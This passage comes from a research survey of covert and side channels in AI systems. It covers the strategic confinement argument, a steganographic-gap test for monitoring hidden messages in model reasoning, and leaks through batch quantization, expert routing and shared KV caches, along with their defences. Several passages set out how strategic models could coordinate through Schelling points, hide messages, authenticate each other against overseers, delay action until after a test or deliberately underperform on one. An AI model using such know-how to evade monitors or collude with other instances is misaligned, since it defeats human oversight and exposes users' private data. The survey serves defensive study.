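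A scheme built for one kind of communication can sometimes hide many more bits per document, but Berndt and Liśkiewicz showed that this depends on the channel. If one-way functions exist, then on some channels the number of bits an efficient scheme can hide per document grows at most logarithmically with the key's length. Their example uses digital signatures and resembles signed email. Other channels allow far higher rates, including some that a program can sample efficiently. A program can also sample text from a language model, which fits the finding by Rinberg and colleagues that hidden messages can use nearly all of that text's entropy.

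These theorems show that undetectable schemes exist. Whether a given model could carry one out, with or without tools, is a question for experiments.

### Why a limit on bits may not limit harm

Lampson's last resort against a channel that nobody can close was to reduce its capacity. In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt argued that this protects the customer much less when the programs at both ends can reason. He calls this the strategic confinement problem. The argument has four premises:

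1. Some capacity remains, because the customer needs the service and cannot check its bill exactly. Her one guarantee is that the owner learns no more than the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages.
2. The service and its owner are strategic. Each can reason about what the other knows and how the other will interpret a signal.
3. They share knowledge about the world, which gives them "Schelling points", or choices that seem obvious to both without discussion. Two people who have to name the same French city without conferring will probably both say Paris.
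4. The confidential data contain a fact that is short but very damaging, and both parties recognise it as the one that matters.

Because the parties' shared knowledge already determines which question is being answered, the channel has to carry only the answer, which may be a single bit. Limiting the number of leaked bits therefore does not necessarily limit the harm.

Suppose a service processes a medical record of 10,000 bits, and engineers have proved that at most one bit, or 0.01% of the record, can reach the service's owner. An ordinary faulty program might leak one binary digit of the patient's postcode, which is nearly worthless. A strategic service could instead use the bit to report whether the patient has HIV. The guarantee holds in both cases, but in the second the owner learns what the patient most wanted to keep private. If the service processes 1,000 such records, it can leak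 1,000 diagnoses in 1,000 bits, a tenth of the length of one record.

According to Schroeder de Witt, engineers who infer low harm from low leakage tacitly assume that the sender will not pick out the most harmful fact. This assumption is safe for a conventional program, which is not designed to single out a credit score from the rest of a file. It may fail for language models, which can work out which facts matter. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which models settled on the same obvious conventions without communicating. Preliminary work suggests that independent agents' ability to agree reliably on a scheme depends on repeated interaction, common knowledge and shared material.

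The argument is about what the parties could do, and doesn't show that any particular model would try to do it. Schroeder de Witt accepts that agents with suitable goals would not cause the harm, but thinks such goals are hard to specify reliably.

### When the link between bits and harm holds

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity does support a conclusion about harm if the defender can also establish any one of three things:

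- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties do not share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

For language models, the first two are hard to establish. The models' usefulness depends on their ability to reason, and two instances with the same weights have learned the same things about the world.

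Comparing a channel's capacity with the entropy of a damaging fact looks more promising, because engineers can calculate both, but the entropy can be tiny, and a capacity just below it may still be too high. If 1% of patients have a disease, the answer to "does this patient have it?" has an entropy of only 0.08 bit. If half of them have it, the entropy is one bit. A channel that then delivers the right answer 90% of the time has a capacity of only 0.53 bit, well below the entropy, yet most patients would regard a 90% reliable report of their diagnosis as a serious breach. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets the stricter requirement that the channel carry almost no information about the damaging fact, which for a strategic sender amounts to removing the channel.

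The classical limits still bound harm when the harm depends on sending many bits. A thief who wants a working copy of a model needs most of its weights, and no single bit, however well chosen, can replace them. A slow channel therefore delays the theft equally whether or not the sender is strategic.

Many cases fall between these extremes. The 1993 guide treats a leak of satellite images as tolerable, partly because it would expose only a small share of the collection. That reasoning is sound if the images are about equally sensitive. But if a few show something vital, a strategic sender will send those first, or will use one bit to report whether a particular base is empty.

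Earlier researchers had separated leakage from harm. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion addressed short secrets such as keys. Researchers in quantitative information flow measure a leak by its value to an attacker, and some of their models include attackers who adapt. Game theorists have known since the 1970s that a very small signal can steer players towards one outcome among many. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges most of this work and claims only to show what it implies for confinement. In the older leakage models, the analyst decides in advance what each piece of information is worth, whereas Schroeder de Witt considers agents that choose what to send and can reduce a long record to the one short answer that does the most damage.

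### Two objections

One objection is that this is merely data compression, with the parties' common knowledge as the shared codebook, and that Lampson's framework already allowed for any code. Schroeder de Witt agrees that the mechanism can be described this way, but replies that the danger is that a strategic sender keeps the information that will do the most harm, while an ordinary compressor tries to preserve the whole record.

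A more serious objection is that progress in AI helps the overseer too. A more capable monitor can interpret messages better, probe systems more effectively and find more channels. Schroeder de Witt replies that the two sides do not gain equally, because agents can counter each of these improvements. They can disguise their messages to prevent interpretation, authenticate one another so that an overseer cannot pose as an accomplice, and send only the most damaging fact when a channel's capacity is reduced. Agents also become directly better at building channels and coordinating as their planning, coding and understanding of other agents improve.

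This reply is plausible for the defences it covers, but the note does not measure how fast either side improves. A more capable defender could also use a better model to remove the diagnosis from the record before the service sees it, or to recognise and block whatever the owner tries to do with the information. Schroeder de Witt allows for such measures, writing that watching for the effects of a leak may help if they become visible in time. He also recommends designing systems so that even an undetected message cannot cause unacceptable harm.

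### The steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose detecting hidden messages by their effects. They argue that Cachin's test is circular for a model's written reasoning, because an overseer would have to know which samples are innocent before describing what innocent reasoning looks like. But a hidden message is normally meant to help someone do something, so if a text helps a reader who knows the code more than an equally able reader who doesn't, it probably contains something only the first reader can use.

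The method compares a receiver, which can decode any hidden content in a text, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. An auditor gives both a task with known answers and scores them with and without the text.

Let *X* be the task, *Y* the correct answer and *Z* the suspicious text. For each reader, U(*Y* | *X*) is the best average score the reader can achieve from the task alone, and U(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) is the best average score with the text as well. The usable information in the text is the improvement:

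I = U(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − U(*Y* | *X*).

The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

Dividing Δ by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap. If both improvements are positive and the gap is too, this is the fraction of the text's usable information that the sentinel cannot get at. Suppose the task is to say whether patients have a disease that affects half of them, and the text is a summary that the service has written for each patient:

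| Reader | Correct without the text | Correct with the text | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 30 percentage points, and the normalised gap is 0.75. The calculation subtracts the scores receivers get without the text, because otherwise a receiver who simply knew more medicine would seem to be reading a hidden message.

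The auditor can run the test without the key, the code or a sample of innocent text, but she needs access to the receiver. That access is easy to get when she suspects a model of hiding notes to itself in its reasoning, because the same model is both sender and receiver. She must also be able to intercept the text, replay it to both readers and test their responses without real consequences, and the effect must appear before the test ends.

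The gap can reveal even a message that is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, because it depends on what readers do rather than how the text looks. It also measures how useful the hidden information is, so a single bit that reveals a diagnosis can produce a large gap, while a long hidden message that is irrelevant to the task produces none. It therefore suits the kind of leak that Schroeder de Witt describes better than capacity does. Anwar and colleagues also use it to check whether paraphrasing a text removes hidden content.

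The normalised gap includes Cachin's idea of security as a special case. Suppose the task is to say whether a text carries a hidden message, both answers are equally likely, the receiver always knows the answer, and the sentinel is the best possible statistical test. The normalised gap is then 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of texts with and without a hidden message. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. In the example where a word appears in 50% of ordinary letters and 60% of letters with a hidden message, TV is 0.1 and the gap is 0.9. The gap ranges from 0, when the sentinel can always detect the message, to 1, when security is perfect.

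### Proven limits of the gap

A text with a gap of zero can still contain a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues proved this in two ways, assuming that the receiver and sentinel are equally good at using the text's open content.

Their first result is that, for any test setting, there can be a hidden message that is useless to the receiver during the test but becomes useful once the receiver learns some further fact. That fact could be on a website that an agent can read only after deployment, or it could be whether the model is being tested. An auditor can reduce this risk by making the test resemble real use, but she may be unable to reproduce everything an agent will encounter.

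The other result is that, for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces a gap of zero on every listed task but a positive gap on a task outside the list. For instance, an auditor who asks only about treatment costs and appointment dates may miss a hidden diagnosis. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to find the answer to a maths problem, but large when the task was to notice a remark about being tested.

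Adding tasks to the list still helps, because a hidden message escapes detection only if it gives the receiver no advantage on any of them. Each new task can therefore only reduce the set of messages that escape. An auditor who knows which facts would do the most harm can test for those first.

A positive gap does not prove that anyone hid a message. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the text is a noisy measurement that points to one of two equally likely answers. The receiver interprets it sensibly and is right 69% of the time, while the sentinel is too weak to use it, always gives the same answer and is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points, even though the text contains no code. They recommend repeating the test with several sentinels of different abilities, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a hidden message.

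The definition also refers to each reader's best possible score, but an auditor sees only the scores her prompts elicit. She may raise a false alarm if she underestimates the sentinel's best score, or miss a message if she underestimates the receiver's. A receiver that recognises the test could also deliberately do badly. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than in an ordinary test, because the receiver would have to match the sentinel's score without knowing which sentinel the auditor is using. They regard delay as the method's main security weakness, because a receiver that stores the hidden information and acts on it only after the test will show no gap.

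## Laboratory tests: inputs that affect one another inside a shared model

When a service runs many users' requests in one batch, each answer should depend only on that user's input. This is mathematically guaranteed in an ordinary language model, because the network applies the same weights to every input and never combines one user's numbers with another's. However, some techniques that make models cheaper to run combine data from different users' inputs. Laboratory tests have shown that one user can then change another's answer or work out what another user's text contains.

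Even without those techniques, the output for one input can depend slightly on the others in its batch, because the size of the batch can affect rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main reason commercial models can answer the same prompt differently even when the software always picks the most likely token. The article does not count this as a leak between users, because the effect depends on how many requests the server is handling, not on what they contain. It still strictly violates noninterference, but like the load on Lampson's shared machine, it reveals little more than how busy the server is.

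### One scale for the whole batch

Dynamic quantization sets the scale for rounding while the model runs. If all the users in a batch share one scale, the content of one user's input can also affect another user's output.

A common 8-bit format has 256 levels, numbered from 0 to 255. The software spreads them evenly over the range of the numbers in the batch, so the gap between two levels is

scale = (max − min) / 255.

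If the numbers in a batch range from −1 to 1.04, the scale is 2.04 / 255 = 0.008, and the software rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 0.008. It stores the value 0.325 as 0.328. If another input in the batch raises the maximum to 4.1, the scale becomes 5.1 / 255 = 0.02, and the software stores the same 0.325 as 0.320. The first user's input has not changed, but the network continues its calculation with a different number.

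A neighbour has this effect at a given layer only if it sets the maximum or the minimum. But the software computes a new scale at every layer, and in a deep network the effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly. The final probabilities therefore carry a trace of the neighbour's input, which makes this a side channel.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, tested how much an outsider could learn from that trace. The attacker shared a batch with a victim, knew which model was running, and saw the probability the model assigned to its most likely next token. Each batch held only two inputs, one from each party. The victim's texts were up to 20 tokens long, and the three language models were tiny by current standards, with between 1 million and 135 million parameters (weights).

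| Model | Victim's text | Runs completed, out of 100 | Tokens recovered in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100% |
| TinyStories-1M | Wikipedia articles | 12 | 99.6% |
| TinyStories-1M | News | 8 | 100% |
| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia articles | 96 | 99.6% |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia articles | 88 | 100% |

The recovery rates of 99.6% to 100% exclude every run that exceeded a four-hour limit. This matters little for the two larger models but a lot for TinyStories-1M, which was trained only on children's stories and whose runs rarely finished in time on other text. Foerster and colleagues consider those failures unrepresentative because a real attacker would be trying to recover text that the model itself was generating, which would be easy for it to predict.

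Tests on image classifiers showed a clearer limit, because the trace could identify a picture the attacker already had but revealed almost nothing about a new one. When the attacker's collection included the exact picture of a handwritten digit that the victim submitted, the trace identified it in 58 of 60 trials. Without that picture, the attacker tried to name the digit and was right only 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Language models are more exposed because their vocabulary is a finite public list, so an attacker's collection can include every possible token.

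The risk depends on which software an operator uses and how it is set up. Foerster and colleagues surveyed the main programs for running models:

| Software | Settings with one scale for the whole batch | Settings without that problem |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 8-bit floating-point (FP8) quantization applied as the model loads and runs | Models quantized beforehand with a companion tool, LLM Compressor |
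| SGLang | One optional FP8 setting | Its 8-bit integer settings and its other FP8 settings |
| ONNX Runtime | Its standard dynamic quantization function | None listed |
| PyTorch | The default in its quantization tools | None listed |
| DeepSpeed | None listed | Its ZeroQuant method |
| TensorRT-LLM | None listed | Default modes, which fix the scales in advance |

Three of these programs use the shared scale by default, but only when the operator has turned on that kind of quantization. An operator who runs vLLM without it is not affected.

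Computing a separate scale for each token closes the channel completely, because one user's numbers then can't affect how the software rounds another's. Many language model servers already do this because it is more accurate. Most defences against covert channels slow the machine down, but this one adds little overhead and can even be faster, since the processor no longer has to search the whole batch for the largest and smallest values. Operators can also fix the scales in advance from sample data, though that is usually less accurate.

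Foerster and colleagues tested language models on their own processors, not on a commercial service, where noise would make the signal harder to detect. When they sent one short prompt 20 times to a company that hosts a Llama model, with random sampling switched off, the reported probabilities still varied from run to run. Differences in hardware, software and hidden sampling settings could all contribute, and larger batches would add more noise. As with the noisy channels of the 1970s and 1980s, noise makes the leak slower and less reliable but does not prove that it is gone.

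### Checking that users' inputs stay separate

Operators can check for leaks before anyone demonstrates one. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) proposed a program that can prove noninterference between the users in a batch, meaning that one user's input cannot affect another's output. They designed it to detect connections between users that someone has deliberately planted in a model's structure, but it also finds accidental ones.

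The program examines the model's graph, which lists every operation and the values that go into it. It gives each user in the batch a numbered label and works out which users' inputs could have affected each value. For each value, it stores only the lowest and highest of those users' labels, because keeping full lists for so many values would be slow.

For example, a value that depends only on user 3 has the label (3, 3), and one that depends only on user 7 has the label (7, 7). If an operation adds the two, the result gets the lower first number and the higher second number, which makes its label (3, 7). The two numbers differ, so the value depends on more than one user. Later operations can never raise the first number or lower the second, so the numbers stay different. The model's weights have a neutral label that doesn't affect the labels it is combined with. If every user's output ends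 up with only that user's label, the users cannot affect one another through the graph.

Noninterference is very hard to prove for the content of a model's answers, but separation between users is a much simpler property. Separation depends on how the operations are connected, so the proof holds whatever weights the model has learned.

Küchler and colleagues applied the check to 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. It proved that 361 kept users separate and found leaks in 269. The leaks came from a standard operation for dynamic quantization that takes the minimum and maximum over the whole batch. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check.

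The other 1,050 files received neither verdict. The check works only on models in the ONNX file format, and only if all the sizes in the calculation are fixed and the program has a rule for every operation. A proof holds only for the input sizes that the program examined, so a planted connection that becomes active at another size could go undetected. The check does not cover timing or the software around the model, including the handling of the key-value cache. A positive result shows that information could flow, but not how much. Küchler and colleagues note that the quantization leaks they found may be difficult to exploit.

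### Competition for experts

Mixture-of-experts models can also connect users through routing. If a router sends each token to the experts that score highest for it, the token's route depends only on the text it belongs to. But some experts may then receive far more tokens than others, which wastes hardware. Two common ways of balancing the load make tokens from different users compete for experts.

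A mixture-of-experts model can cap the number of tokens that each expert accepts. Suppose two users have two tokens each, all four tokens score highest for the same expert, and that expert has room for two. If the router starts with the first user's tokens, they fill the expert. The second user's tokens then skip it or go to another one, which can change the second user's answer.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, demonstrated this with Mixtral-8x7B, a model with eight experts in each layer, two of which process each token. An attacker who controlled seven of the eight inputs in a batch made the model get the eighth, a simple sum, wrong. The attack failed on the unmodified model, which has no cap by default, so the researchers added a cap of 38 tokens per expert. The batch contained 96 tokens, so an even share was 24 per expert. The attack also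 failed when the cap was at least half the batch, or twice the even share. The researchers called the setting a toy one and said it was unclear whether such attacks threatened deployed models.

In the other method, expert choice, each expert instead takes a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens from the batch. This balances the load perfectly, but whether an expert processes one user's token depends on the scores of other users' tokens.

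Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, showed that this dependence can reveal text. Their attack recovered 4,833 of the 4,838 letters in 1,000 common English words, but under conditions very favourable to the attacker. The researchers used only the first two layers of Mixtral and replaced its normal router with expert choice. The attacker had a copy of the model, decided where each input went in the batch, could repeat the test with the same secret, and knew that the secret contained only lower-case letters and spaces. The researchers wrote that the attack was not feasible against real systems at the time.

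| How the router assigns tokens | Can one user's input affect another's? |
|---|---|
| Each token goes to its highest-scoring experts, with no cap | No |
| Each token goes to its highest-scoring experts, with a cap smaller than the batch | Yes |
| Each expert selects tokens from the whole batch | Yes |
| Each expert selects tokens from one user's text at a time | No, but later tokens can affect earlier ones |

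Removing the cap, or raising it to the size of the batch, closes the path that Hayes and colleagues found, but uses more computation and memory. Shuffling the batch, using a larger cap and adding randomness to the choice of experts each stopped their particular attack, but none of these guarantees protection. For expert choice, Yona and colleagues mainly recommend keeping different users' data independent during routing.

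A routing record can also reveal text to someone who has no input in the batch. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, studied an observer who sees only which experts processed each token. The observer could be a company that hosts part of a model on its own machines, or anyone with access to detailed logs.

The experiment used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers with 32 experts each and selects four experts per token in every layer. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so one layer's choice can carry at most log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits, and 24 layers can carry at most 363 bits. The model uses some combinations much more often than others, which lowers the limit to about 206 bits. The true figure is lower still because the layers' choices partly repeat one another. But identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088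 takes only 17.6 bits, so a record of the selected experts has more than enough capacity to identify each token.

Nuriyev and Kulp trained a second network on routing records from 100 million tokens to turn such records back into text. On new 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly, compared with 63.1% for a simpler network that processed each token's record separately. The test records came from all 24 layers of the model that had supplied the training records, and the researchers did not measure the method's accuracy on long texts, partial records or other models. Random errors in the records reduced the accuracy but did not remove the leak.

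The paper's main recommendation is that operators protect routing records as carefully as the text itself. The result also shows that a signal can look very different from readable text and still contain most of that text.

### When a model learns to use a path

In all of these tests, a person used suitable software to collect and interpret the signal. The tests prove that a path exists under conditions that favour the attacker, but they do not show that a model could send or notice a message along it. Some evidence on that question comes from training, where networks have learned to exploit side effects that their designers had overlooked.

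Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. If a side effect contains a hint about the right answer, using the hint reduces the loss, so training tends to strengthen the network's reliance on it, even if nobody intends this.

An early example appears in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), which describes an image network that had to match two altered versions of the same picture. The network used batch normalization, which adjusts each activation according to the average and spread of the values in the batch. It soon found an easy way to score well and appeared to "cheat". The paper suggests that batch normalization may have leaked information between the pictures. Shuffling the pictures so that the two versions were normalized in different groups solved the problem. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*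 (2021) reports that other researchers met the same behaviour, and that some avoided it with a form of normalization that does not use the batch.

Language models have done something similar with expert choice. During training, a language model processes a whole passage at once but has to predict each token without access to the later ones. Expert choice breaks that rule because later tokens compete with earlier ones for places. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated that the assignments in one layer can carry more than

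K log₂ [(1 − R) / R] bits per token,

where K is the average number of experts per token and R is K divided by the total number of experts. With two experts out of 16, R is 0.125 and the formula gives 5.6 bits. Nine such layers can carry about 50 bits, and naming the next token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15.

Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, tested whether training exploited these hints about later tokens. They reduced the groups in which tokens competed from 8,192 tokens to 512, which should make the hints easier to exploit. The loss fell by about 10%, an abnormally large drop. When they shuffled the tokens so that each no longer competed mainly with the ones that followed it, the abnormal drop largely disappeared. They proposed balancing the load according to earlier batches instead, which gives the model no information about later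 tokens.

The closest parallel to the quantization study is MatX's *Future leakage in block-quantized attention* (January 2026). In this case, the shared scale covered a block of up to 32 numbers from successive tokens in one text. A large number near the end of the block raised the scale, so small numbers near the beginning rounded to zero. The network could use those zeros as a hint about later tokens.

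MatX trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with the leak and one without, and measured their loss on new text in two ways. In the first measurement, the models processed the whole text at once, so later tokens could affect the scale. In the second, they processed one token at a time, which prevented this.

| Model | Loss, whole text at once | Loss, one token at a time |
|---|---|---|
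| With the leak | 2.56 | 2.66 |
| Without the leak | 2.64 | 2.64 |

The leaky model was better than the other only when it had access to hints from later tokens. Without them it was slightly worse, so it had come to rely on them. Leaving out quantization in the small part of the calculation where earlier and later tokens share a block eliminated the gap between the two kinds of loss. Comparing these losses is therefore a useful test for such leaks.

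These results show that a network can learn to read information from rounding errors, although no one designed them to carry any. But the information passed between parts of a single text or a single training batch, and training directly rewarded the network for using it. Instances that answer different users' requests normally get no such reward, and their weights stay fixed while they work, so they cannot gradually learn a code from one another. Training several instances together in shared batches and scoring them as a team would come closer to the conditions in which these leaks arose, but none of the experiments tested that.

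A deployed instance would also have difficulty receiving a signal, because its input is normally only text, without the exact probabilities that the attacker read in the quantization study. An agent that can query the service from outside might be able to collect those probabilities, but these studies did not test agents either.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request when it arrives alone also refuse it in a batch. On three small models, automatic scoring suggested that the outcome changed in 0.51% of safety tests. A manual check of 63 apparent changes found only 17 real ones, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were refusals in different words. One person did the checking, so the corrected figure is approximate. Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged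 from zero to 2.39%.

Another part of the study varied which requests ran alongside the one being tested, and found no overall effect. This is weak evidence that the other requests have no influence, because the test could not detect changes smaller than about 4.7 percentage points, and the study confirmed that the requests shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. The few outcomes that changed mostly went from refusal to compliance.

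Kadadekar also re-ran 55 tests whose outcomes had changed before. With vLLM's normal settings, 22 changed again. None changed in "batch-invariant" mode, which keeps the order of addition the same whatever the batch size. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for a version that runs on Ascend processors, describes the mode as a beta feature. Fixing the order of addition does not solve the problem in the quantization study, where tokens share a scale, so an operator who wants to keep users' inputs separate has to check for both problems.

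## Measurements of serving systems: shared caches and response times

A reply starts sooner when the key-value cache already holds the results for the opening of the request, because the software only has to process the rest. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the difference on an Nvidia A100 processor with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters took 149.6 milliseconds to produce its first token when the opening was new and 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached. Such savings are common because many applications put the same long instructions before every user's question.

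If several users share the cache, a user who gets a quick reply also learns that someone has recently sent the same opening. Unlike leaks within a batch, this side channel does not require the two users to be active at the same time, because results can stay in the cache long after the request that created them.

The two texts must match from the first token, because each token's stored results depend on all the tokens before it. vLLM also stores the results in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and a block counts as a match only if all 16 tokens are identical. An observer who knows nothing about the next block would therefore have to guess 16 tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possibilities.

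But the observer often knows most of the text. Addagada gives the example of a bank whose software always asks the model to show the transactions for a certain account. Only the account number is unknown, and its eight digits allow just 100 million possibilities. The observer needs only one request to check whether someone recently asked about a particular account, whatever the block size.

### Audits of commercial services

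Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They timed replies to prompts whose openings they had sent before and to entirely new prompts, then compared the two sets of times with a statistical test. To find out who shared a cache, they sent the original and timed prompts from different accounts, either in the same organisation or in separate ones.

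Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight services. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all their customers. They reported their findings to the providers before publishing, and at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) lists which users now share a cache at the main providers. OpenAI keeps a separate cache for each organisation, Microsoft's Azure for each subscription and Google for each project. Anthropic recently switched from a separate cache for each organisation to one for each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. vLLM still shares its cache among all users by default. After a public security notice in 2025, its developers added an optional "salt", an extra value that becomes part of the cache's index, so that only requests with the same salt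 can share cached entries.

These boundaries separate one paying customer from another. They do not separate the people who reach a model through the same customer's account.

### Relays that pool their customers

A relay sells access to many companies' models through one account. Each customer has a key for the relay, but the relay may forward everyone's requests under a single key. The model provider then treats the relay's customers as one customer, so they all share one cache.

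Sun, Cai and colleagues investigated leaks through shared caches in *KeyPooling* (August 2026). They could detect cached input without timing responses, because providers report how many input tokens came from the cache and charge less for them. This makes the leak a storage channel, which a program can read without a clock and which network delays do not distort.

Each test used two accounts that the researchers controlled and a long random text that nobody else would send:

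| Request | Cached tokens reported | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Account A sends the text | 0 | Puts the text in the cache |
| Account B sends the same text | 1,408 | Shows whether B can reuse A's results |
| Account A repeats the text | 1,408 | Confirms that caching worked |
| Account B sends a different text | 0 | Rules out a service that reports reuse for everything |

These figures come from tests of five open-source relay programs connected to OpenAI. None gives customers separate provider keys by default, and all five leaked when two customers shared a key. They also leaked when connected to Anthropic.

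The researchers then tested OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. On one route, account B could reuse account A's text in all five trials when the relay supplied the provider key, and in none of five when each customer supplied their own. They also found leaks for 12 of the 28 eligible models in a week of OpenRouter's usage rankings. Those 12 carried 33.7% of the 28 models' traffic. For one other model, they found no leak on the route they tested. Results for eleven were inconclusive, and four were not tested. The problem therefore recurs among popular models, but the results don't show what share of requests it exposes, because all the tests used the same pair of accounts.

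In one experiment, Sun and colleagues hid a sequence of eight words, each chosen from four known options, and used the leak to recover all eight through a commercial relay. The sequence contained 16 bits, and the experiment took 258 requests, including controls. Two runs with eight options per word ended early because a request unexpectedly missed the cache. They found no stable way to extract arbitrary text.

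A relay cannot easily give every customer a separate cache. Anthropic allows an organisation up to 100 workspaces, so a relay with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace. In the researchers' model, separating customers completely would also multiply the cost of input by 2.3 to 3.1, because they could no longer share cached copies of the long public instructions that come with many AI agents. Separating customers only after those instructions would add 1.7% to 2.5% to the cost.

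### What a busy server does to the signal

Response times are a noisier signal than reported token counts. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (September 2026) measured how much noise other users add. He used a vLLM server that handled real users' requests throughout the study, and added simulated users to vary the load.

The main measure was the difference between the average cached and uncached response times, divided by their typical variation. It fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two simulated users became active. Increasing the number of users to four and then eight caused no further detectable drop.

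A larger experiment of 120 runs compared pairs of requests, one cached and one not, and counted how often the cached one was faster. If each comparison counts as one use of a binary symmetric channel, the formula 1 − H(*p*) gives a rough capacity:

| Share of the measurement that overlapped with simulated requests | Cached request was faster | Capacity per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.5% | 0.11 bit |
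| 61% | 52.5% | 0.002 bit |
| Almost 100% | 58.4% | 0.02 bit |

At the worst point, a receiver would need more than 500 comparisons per bit. The signal partly recovered under constant load, and reliability was more closely related to how much the load fluctuated than to how heavy it was, possibly because a short burst of traffic can slow only one request in a pair, while constant traffic slows both.

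The drop also appeared on a vLLM system spread over two machines, but two small tests with SGLang were inconclusive. On vLLM at least, measurements on a quiet machine can greatly overstate how much leaks from a busy one, though an observer can wait for a quiet period.

The table also covers only one way of reading the signal, and only a sender who is not trying to communicate. In all the studies in this section, the people whose text leaked did not know it was leaking, so these are side channels. A deliberate sender could agree on a signal with the receiver beforehand and repeat it when noise interfered, which would remove most of the guessing. A covert channel might therefore carry more information than these studies measured, but none of them tested whether a model could use one.

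### Defences and their costs

Giving each user a separate cache is the simplest defence. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, ran three published attacks on servers with and without it. On a model with 14 billion parameters, the most successful attack recovered 92.4% of its targets from an undefended server. With separate caches, no attack recovered more than 1% on any of the three models tested. But separate caches made the 14-billion-parameter model take 44% to 46% longer to begin a typical reply, because it had to process the same prompt openings again for each user.

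Pennas and colleagues built CacheSolidarity, which lets users share an opening until one user reuses text that another user put in the cache. It then marks where the reuse stopped, and other users can no longer reuse the original user's text beyond that point. This blocks someone who tries one guess after another, while ordinary users keep most of the benefit of sharing. Replies were up to 30% faster than with separate caches.

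Pennas and colleagues proved that an attacker learns nothing about other users' text from cache hits and misses, except in two cases. The system does not protect a secret in the first block, or one that the attacker guesses correctly on the first attempt. In four collections of real prompts, 0.01% to 1.35% of the prompts had a secret in the first block, and an attacker could guess a secret on the first attempt in an average of 3.24%.

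Addagada's system, KVGov, derives a salt for each user from a secret key and can apply it at the point where the shared template ends. Users then share the cached results for the template but nothing after it. With a 2,000-token template and 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With a 1,500-token template, the estimate falls to 63%. Addagada measured the leak on real hardware but tested the defence only in simulation.

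Mirage, which Yan and Zhang proposed in November 2026, leaves the cache shared and hides its effect on response times. It counts how many different continuations each user has tried after a sensitive opening. The first continuation is answered without added delay. If the user quickly tries another, Mirage delays the whole reply so that it starts about as late as a slow uncached one. It delays every token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the next few arrive in a telltale burst. The processor handles other requests during the delay.

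| Defence | What users share | Leakage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Nothing | Attacks recovered at most 1% of targets | First token 44–46% later on a 14-billion-parameter model |
| CacheSolidarity | Openings, until a second user reuses them | Secrets in the first block and correct first guesses | Some reuse lost, but replies up to 30% faster than with separate caches |
| KVGov | The template only | Whether someone has used the template | An estimated 7% of the saving, if the template is long |
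| Mirage | Everything | Attacks recovered at most 0.4% of targets | About 270 milliseconds per delayed reply; almost nothing for public text |

Mirage comes with a proof that limits how fast an attacker can learn a secret. Let H be the entropy of the secret in bits, N the number of guesses that pass without delay, and δ the most that a delayed reply can reveal, also in bits. If each undelayed guess reveals at most one bit, an attacker who wants to recover the secret with almost no risk of error needs at least

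N + (H − N) / δ

guesses. Yan and Zhang trained a classifier to distinguish delayed cached replies from uncached ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from which they estimate δ at about 0.06. A 16-bit secret would then take at least 251 guesses.

This number depends on the classifier, and a better one could raise δ. The paper's tests with the timing of every token produced scores of up to 0.63. The same conversion gives a δ of about 0.26 for that score, which reduces the minimum to 59 guesses. The proof also assumes that Mirage recognises all the guesses as continuations of the same sensitive opening, and that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more.

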